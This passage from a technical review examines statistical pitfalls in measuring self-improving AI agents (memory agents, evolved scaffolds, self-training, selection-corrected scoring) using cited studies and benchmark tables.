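Fresh trials could show which skills help. Suppose the agent uses each of the five skills with the best records on 100 new tasks. It now has to correct for only five tests, so it can allow each a 1% chance of a false positive, which means requiring 72 successes. A skill with a true success rate of 80% would pass 98% of the time, and a useless one less than 1% of the time. The 500 new uses add only 10% to the 5,000 already in the ledger. Each skill's original 25 results must not count towards the 72, because the agent chose the skill on the basis of those results.

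A smaller improvement would remain uncertain, since a skill with a true success rate of 70% would pass only 38% of the time. Good skills outside the top five would also not be retested.

This test assumes that the agent would succeed on exactly 60% of the new tasks without the skill. That assumption may be wrong if the agent chooses the tasks itself. The agent could instead pick 200 suitable tasks and use the skill on a random half of them. The comparison would then be fair however the agent chose the tasks, but a skill with a true success rate of 80% would pass only about 78% of the time, because the baseline would also have sampling error.

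### Where skills differ from trading strategies

Some of the finance methods need data that a skill library does not normally have. The Reality Check resamples the same days for every trading rule, but skills usually have records on different tasks, so there are no shared tasks to resample. To use this method, the agent would first have to run every skill on the same tasks, including tasks for which it would not normally choose that skill.

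Chance error is simpler to calculate for skills because no adjustment for skewness and kurtosis is needed. If each use either succeeds or fails, and the uses are independent, the standard error depends only on the number of uses and the success rate. But a success rate counts every failure equally, so it would not show that a skill occasionally deletes a user's files.

An investor who splits money between two strategies gets the average of their returns, before trading costs, but an agent that combines two heuristics can do worse than it would with either alone. In one test in *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent solved 33% of 21 unreliable tasks with no help, 67% with a skill for checking its work, and 52% with a longer prompt. With both, it solved only 43%. These figures come from few tasks, but they suggest that two heuristics that have each passed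 a fair test still need to be tested together.

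## Reported self-improvement measured again with repeats and controls

Studies of self-improving agents usually report how much better the whole agent performs, not which of its heuristics work. Checking a reported improvement requires tasks that played no part in selection, several runs of the whole self-improvement loop, and a comparison with other uses of the same computing budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts how often researchers report these checks.

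Among 90 studies in which the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used for selection, but only 22% tested the results of two or more full runs. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were 45% and 14%. In 26 of the studies, the researchers claimed that the system had become better at improving itself, but only four gave an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget. Without that control, the later version may do better only because it starts from a better system.

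These counts are based on what researchers report, so finding out how many of the gains are real requires running the systems again.

### Memory agents and the order of tasks

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran two agents that write notes after each task and use them on later ones. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step workflows and puts all of them in the prompt. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after each success or failure, then retrieves the most relevant ones. Neither agent tests whether a note helps before keeping it.

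The agents worked on three sets of web tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer management software). Earlier studies had usually reported a single run in the benchmark's default order. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times with GPT-5-mini, and also shuffled the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks into two random orders. Order does not affect the agent without memory, because it handles each task separately. The table shows average success rates.

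| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first random order | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second random order | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first random order | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second random order | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
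| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Run-to-run variation could explain ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena in the default order. The p-value was 0.23 with three runs and 0.07 with six. Comparing single runs would have been even less informative, because the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, estimated from how often the agent without memory gets different results on the same task.

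In the random orders, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. That noise is too small to explain the loss, which appeared in both orders, so task order is the likely cause. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two groups of tasks, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the 150th. An agent that starts with easy tasks probably bases more of its early notes on successes.

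The effect of order varied between benchmarks and models. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the agent without memory in every order. On WebArena, in one random order, it scored lower than the agent without memory, by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The original ReasoningBank study reported a gain of 7.2 points with Gemini-2.5-Pro, while Ye and colleagues found a gain of 2.0 points in the default order. However, Ye and colleagues used more tasks and a different baseline agent.

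Memory may also make results less predictable. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. With GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise, and the increase was less consistent with other models. ReasoningBank raised it in only 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

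One of the notes shows how an early success can affect a whole run. A map website failed to load, so the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance. The question was only whether the trip took less than an hour, and the rough estimate gave the right answer. The agent saved this method as a lesson and used it on later map tasks. It used the method more often in runs where it had saved it earlier.

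Other notes came from misleading failures. In one task the agent correctly answered "$0.00", but the grader expected "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then wrote a note about checking the user's other accounts. *The Limits of Prompt Based Self Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes a similar problem on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark on which another memory method, ACE, brought no consistent improvement. An audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed found benchmark problems in all 74 and evidence of agent faults in only 35. Because the audit covered only frequently failed tasks, it does not give the defect rate for the whole benchmark.

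Ye and colleagues tried to improve the notes by giving the model that writes them the grading criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. Earlier notes had often recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use. ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in one random order and 1.1 in the other, which by their calculation recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. It was still 2.1 and 3.0 points below the score of the agent without memory. A deployed agent would rarely have access to grading criteria.

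### Evolved scaffolds against more attempts

Success after repeated attempts can also look like learning. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. If the agent rewrites its scaffold before each attempt, the success will seem to come from the latest rewrite, even if none of the rewrites made any difference.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by giving every method five attempts per task. They ran three models twice each on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Two methods kept the original scaffold. One made five independent attempts, and the other revised its previous attempt each time. The other two methods rewrote the scaffold between attempts, one using a single scaffold for all tasks and the other a separate scaffold for each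 task.

The table's first results column covers runs in which the agent had no tests and had to choose its final answer itself. The second covers runs in which tests showed whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Method | Correct final answer, no tests | Solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
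| Five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One shared scaffold, rewritten | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate scaffold per task, rewritten | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When tests were available, trying rewritten versions of the shared scaffold raised the share of tasks solved from 67.6% to 79.0%. But five attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%, so extra attempts can account for the whole rise. The evolved scaffold succeeded in 69.7% of single attempts, a gain of 2.1 points. Selection could produce a gain of that size. If about 21 of the tasks have uncertain outcomes, as in the earlier Terminal-Bench experiments, the best of five equally good scaffolds should appear about 3 points better than average.

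To find out what carried over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues evolved a shared scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one did not change, and one lost 1.4. When the number of rounds was doubled for the model that had gained, it finished 0.3 points below its starting score.

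Wang and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting. The search may also have found few improvements that could transfer, since the gain on the full benchmark was already small. Ten validation tasks are too few to distinguish similar scaffolds, and 34 test tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit. Run-to-run variation alone gives the average change a standard error of roughly 2 points.

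When the agent evolved a separate scaffold for each task, many of its edits stored facts about that task. One edit put details of a dataset into the prompt so that the agent would count the dataset's tokens correctly. An edit like this can turn a failure into a success on that task, but it won't help with others.

Storing task-specific knowledge is more useful when one task takes a long time. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules the player has to discover. With 2,000 actions per game, letting the agent rewrite its scaffold during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on 19 games and lower on four. The agent with the fixed scaffold had the same budget, so extra attempts cannot explain the gain. The agents wrote tools, for example to compare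 successive screens, and used them more than 100 times per game. Wang and colleagues did not test whether these scaffolds would help in other games.

### Larger gains in Evo-Bench

In *Evo-Bench* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues found much larger gains on new tasks. Nine models each had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve a scaffold for a fixed agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their changes on 160 validation tasks, and the researchers then scored the final scaffold on 448 other tasks. All nine models raised the score, from 29.7 to between 35.9 and 46.3. Luck in selecting scaffolds on the validation tasks cannot explain these gains, because they were measured on separate tasks.

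The largest gain was 16.6 points, and about four fifths of it came from search tasks. The starting scaffold could only run shell commands and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching and reading web pages, which helped raise the score on search tasks from 11.7 to 44.5. The score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. The missing tools probably explain much of the difference from Terminal-Bench, where Wang and colleagues think a shell is already enough for most solvable tasks.

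The choice of tasks also favored large gains. Huang and colleagues tried 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 scaffolds and kept the ones where scaffolds that were better overall tended to score higher. Gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. Four models had written the 12 scaffolds, and three of them later took the top three places in the benchmark. Those three may be the strongest models, but the selected tasks may also suit the kind of scaffold they write.

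Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 both scored higher each time the budget increased, from 24 to 36 to 48 hours, but Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. If the budget made no difference, both models' scores would rise in this order by chance about once in 36 times, so the trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Some selection bias remained in the validation scores. GLM-5.2's best validation score reached at least 51.0 during the search, but its final scaffold scored 43.5 on the evaluation tasks. The final scaffold was not necessarily the one with the best validation score, so harmful late changes may explain part of this gap.

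Evo-Bench does not compare improving the scaffold with simply making more attempts, so it does not show that improving the scaffold was the best use of the budget. Even a comparison at equal budgets would be incomplete, because an agent can reuse a better scaffold on every later task, while extra attempts use more compute each time.

### What an untrained model appears to learn

A measured null is the improvement a procedure shows when nothing has changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures one for self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. Researchers sometimes say that training has "expanded" a model's abilities to include a problem if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of tries and the trained model solves it at least once.

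Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 128 tries at each of 60 competition math problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they repeated the evaluation without any training, the model solved seven of those 25. Counting newly solved problems as expansion therefore gave a 28% expansion for a model that had not changed.

This is regression to the mean, because the measure selects problems the model has just done badly on. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 tries in the first evaluation and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second. Each of the seven "expansions" came from a single correct answer in 128 tries.

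Xu and colleagues paired 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, which gave 110 before-and-after pairs. The average expansion was 17.6%, with a range of 0% to 36.4%. Two self-training methods produced expansions of 16.7% to 36.4%, so their results could be chance variation between evaluations. Training on a stronger model's answers produced expansions of 54.5% to 66.7%, well above the untrained model's highest result.

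Requiring two correct answers instead of one still left an average of 5.8% false expansions over the 110 pairs, although it removed all seven in the single comparison. One comparison that finds no false expansions can therefore be badly wrong. Estimates from four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine evaluations to come reliably within 2 percentage points of the figure from all 11. Researchers can get these repeats without running extra evaluations, since every training experiment begins by evaluating the same untrained model.

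A better method pools all the evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 tries per problem, and tests each problem separately while controlling the false discovery rate. Xu and colleagues checked this method by treating each of the 11 evaluations in turn as the trained model and holding it out of the pool, and they found no improvements. The method found improvements on 33 to 37 of the 60 problems after training on a stronger model's answers, and on 4 to 19 after self-training. Few of the self-training improvements were on problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved.

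A developer could likewise run the loop with candidates identical to the incumbent and record the largest apparent gain. This would account for random variation in the agent's answers, but not for rewrites that happen to suit the selection tasks. Giummarra and colleagues' simulation, which randomly flips the signs of task-by-task differences, comes closer to accounting for both.

### Correcting the score after a search

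A developer who has already run a search can still correct the reported score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN:

1. When the search ends, fix a shortlist of candidates and take a pool of tasks that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves. Score the candidates on the first half and give higher-scoring ones more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
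4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten different splits and average the results.

A bootstrap over the tasks then gives a confidence interval without repeating the search.

The experiments used math and law questions, 11 models, two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The best candidate's score on the whole pool exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Using SIREN to decide whether the tuned system beat the default gave the right answer in 167 combinations, compared with 109 when using the best candidate's score.

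Selection luck explains only part of this difference. The reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are only slightly higher for the best candidate. If two candidates score 40% and 30%, their weights are about 52% and 48%. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average quality of the shortlist, while most developers would deploy the best candidate.

The experiments also included a version of repeated splitting that gives all the weight to the winner on the first half. On average, the best candidate's score on the whole pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this version's estimate, and that gap is a better measure of the inflation from selection. This version is the right one for a developer who plans to deploy a single prompt.
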